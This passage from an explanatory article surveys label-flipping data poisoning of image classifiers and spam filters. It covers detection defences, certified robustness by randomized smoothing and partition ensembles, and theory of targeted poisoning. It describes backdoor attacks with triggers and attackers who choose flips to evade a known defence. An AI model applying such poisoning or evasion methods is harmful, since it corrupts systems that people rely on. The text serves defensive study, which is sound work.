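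The neighbour check worked better or worse depending on how the learner measured similarity. Dey and Islam calculated the chance that the check ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the dog attack, the chance was 54.6% when they compared images by the internal features of the poisoned network, because training had made the mislabelled images' features resemble those of their false class. The chance rose to 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on these labels.

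Dey and Islam's best defence averages the DINOv2 features of each class and flags images closer to another class's average than to their own. The table compares it with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend, which searches the poisoned network's features for unusual examples. After each deletion, Dey and Islam trained a new network.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
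|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The last figure overstates what remains of the attack, because a network trained on clean labels also mistakes 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. About a quarter of the attack's effect also remained on two other pairs of classes.

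Deleting the examples with the highest loss worked much worse. This method relies on networks fitting wrong labels late in training, but Dey and Islam measured the loss after training, when the network had already fitted many of them. To catch 90% of the flips in the truck attack, it would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the class-average check.

A defence that ranks flipped labels well doesn't always give a safer network. For the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, ranked flipped labels above correct ones slightly more often than the class-average check did. But with the same number of deletions, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average check. The ranking score covers all 50,000 images, while the new network depends on which few thousand the learner deletes.

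Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knows the defence and picks flips it is unlikely to flag. Against the dog attack, the class-average check then caught only 1.4% of the flips, while the simpler neighbour check caught 58.5% of them. But avoiding detection can weaken the attack. No truck in the data has mostly deer among its neighbours, and forcing the attacker to avoid only the most suspicious flips cut the truck attack's success from 99.9% to 1.7%. Dogs and cats overlap more, with 265 dog images that have mostly cats among their neighbours, so the dog attack weakened gradually.

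This attacker could choose which labels to flip but not which false labels to use, and one who could choose both might do better. The experiments covered only one data set, CIFAR-10, and one type of network. DINOv2's features alone are enough to classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly by comparing neighbours. Random flips, which Dey and Islam didn't test, should therefore be easy to find in this data set, but the check might fail on medical scans or other images unlike those DINOv2 learned from.

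### Adding noise as a defence

A learner can also protect itself by flipping labels at random. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, built a classifier that guarantees, for each answer, how many training labels an attacker could change without changing that answer. In principle, it works as follows:

1. Flip each training label with probability q.
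2. Train a classifier on these labels and record its answer for the test input.
3. Repeat this many times with new random flips.
4. Give the most common answer, and note the share p of the classifiers that gave it.

Suppose an attacker changes r labels before the learner adds its noise. The noise hides much of the change, because a label that the attacker flipped and one that he left alone can both come out either way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of possible noisy labels is

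r(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q).

To change the majority, the attacker has to bring the winning share down from p to one half. That takes a divergence of at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), whatever the learning algorithm. The answer is therefore safe as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

The table gives the number of flips that this formula guarantees an answer can withstand.

| Share of classifiers that agree | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 40% | q = 45% |
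|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| 99% | 0 | 4 | 19 | 80 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 11 | 48 | 194 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same level of agreement, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. At q = 45%, it takes 100 labels to match one clean label, and many classifiers will therefore disagree unless the evidence is very strong.

The guarantee also covers hostile flips already present in the learner's labels. If there are at most r of them, the learner gives the same answer it would have given without them. That answer may still be wrong, because the learner could have made the same mistake with clean labels.

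Random flips by an uninformed group add only a little to the learner's own noise. If the group flips 10% of the labels and the learner then flips 40%, each label is wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42%, close to the 40% from the learner's flips alone.

Training thousands of networks for every answer would be too slow. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains the shortcut. The learner first turns each input into a list of features, using a model trained on other data or without labels, so the attacker can't influence them. It then fits a linear classifier by least squares. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the classifier's score for a test input is

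α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the i-th training label and αᵢ is a weight that depends only on the features. The answer is 1 if the score is at least one half. When the labels change, the learner only has to add up the same weights again. It doesn't even need to simulate the flips, because a standard inequality called the Chernoff bound limits the chance that the score falls on the wrong side of one half. This makes the guarantee certain, whereas estimates based on random trials would leave a small chance of error.

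Rosenfeld and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier is guaranteed to get right despite a given number of label flips. On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, certified accuracy was 75% when the attacker could flip 4% of the labels. An undefended neural network did worse than guessing with the same share of labels flipped. On Dogfish, a set of photographs of dogs and fish, certified accuracy was 81.3% against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier below 1%.

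These figures are for an attacker who can choose a new set of flips for each test input. A real attacker usually must use one set for all test inputs, so the classifier's accuracy could then be higher. Even without an attack, the protection lowered accuracy on the handwritten digits from 99.1% to 94.5%, which is a large loss for a learner that faces only random flips.

### Exact guarantees without added noise

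The smoothing formula is conservative because it must hold for any learning algorithm. The spam filter, for example, blocks a sender after a majority vote over 200 correct labels. With q = 40%, the vote still blocks the sender in 99.7% of rounds, and the formula guarantees this answer against 28 flips, although an attacker would need at least 100 flips to bring the vote to a tie.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, get stronger guarantees by analysing how the classifier computes its output. They use the fact that training an extremely wide neural network gives the same result as a kernel method, which compares each test input with the training examples. If the network trains with a squared-error loss, its score is again a weighted sum of the training labels. In a two-class task,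 the attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels that support the answer, starting with those that contribute most. Counting the flips needed to change the answer gives the exact limit.

In the same sum, choosing which labels to flip helps when their weights are unequal. Suppose 100 labels support an answer, ten with a weight of 6 each and ninety with a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 105. If each flip turns support into equal opposition, flipping nine heavy labels subtracts 108 and reverses the answer. Flipping a random 10% of the labels subtracts only 21 on average. If all 100 labels had the same weight, reversing the answer would take at least 51 flips, however they were chosen.

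Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved a defence that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The learner divides the data without looking at the labels, so each flip can affect only one classifier. Earlier work assumed that a single flip was enough to change a classifier's vote. If nine of ten classifiers agree and a tie keeps the original answer, the attacker has to change five votes, so the earlier guarantees cover only four flips. If changing each vote takes at least 50 flips, the answer is safe against 249.

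This changes how finely a learner should divide its data. Under the old guarantees, many small parts worked better because more classifiers meant more votes to overturn. With the new method, splitting CIFAR-10 into ten parts guaranteed the typical answer against up to 26.5% more flips than splitting it into 1,000. But the exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks, so for ordinary ones Mohgaonkar and colleagues use looser limits on how much each flip can change.

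### Attacks aimed at one answer

Being unpredictable can protect a learner from an attacker who cares about only one prediction. Suppose 10,000 users have rated the same newsletter, and exactly half of the whole population considers it spam. Without an attack, a filter guessing the next user's opinion is wrong half the time. The attacker knows that user's opinion and may flip 100 of the ratings (1%).

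If the filter takes a majority vote, the attacker can make it wrong about 98% of the time, because the leading answer is usually ahead by fewer than 200 ratings and 100 flips can erase that lead. With a million ratings, he could do the same by flipping 0.1% of them.

If the filter instead takes a majority vote among 101 ratings picked at random, the sample contains only one flipped rating on average, which matters only if the vote is almost tied. The filter's error rises to about 58%. Flipping 1% of the ratings at random would leave the error at 50% with either method. Choosing which ratings to flip therefore adds 48 percentage points of error against the full vote but only 8 against the random sample.

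*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extended this result from one newsletter to general learning problems. The attacker sees the training data and the test example, and may replace a share η of the training examples, both inputs and labels. The damage depends on how rich the family of rules is, as measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For a single boundary on a line with a fixed direction, d is 1.

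*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proved that if some rule in the family is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, and a deterministic learner, which uses no randomness, can reach it. The paper also proved that in noisy tasks, where even the best rule makes mistakes, an attacker can in some cases force any deterministic learner to at least twice the best rule's error. If the best rule is wrong almost half of the time, the learner is then wrong almost always, as in the newsletter example.

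Chornomaz and colleagues proved that a randomised learner can keep its extra error in noisy tasks close to √(dη), and that no learner can do much better. Collecting more data doesn't remove this extra error. If dη is 1%, the extra error is on the order of 10% in a noisy task and about 1% in a noise-free one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For a finite family of m rules, their learner picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−t × training error), where t = √(ln m/η). With 1,000 rules and η = 1%, t is about 26. A rule whose training error is 10 percentage points higher than another's is about one-fourteenth as likely to be picked. An attacker who changes 1% of the data can change each rule's weight by a factor of at most 1.3, which limits the attacker's control over the choice. For infinite families, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to make a finite list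 of representative rules.

The protection can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance, but this depends on how the learner uses randomness. If the attacker knew which 101 ratings the newsletter filter would use, he could use all his flips on those. Instead, the filter can calculate the probability that a random sample would lead it to answer "spam", then draw one random number between 0 and 1 and answer "spam" if the number is below that probability. If the attacker can move the probability only from 50% to 58%, seeing the number helps him only when it falls between 0.50 and 0.58.

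The constants in these results are too large to predict the damage in practice. The proven upper limit on the extra error is 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), which falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million. The proven lower limit is √(dη)/36, or about 0.3 percentage points when dη is 1%.
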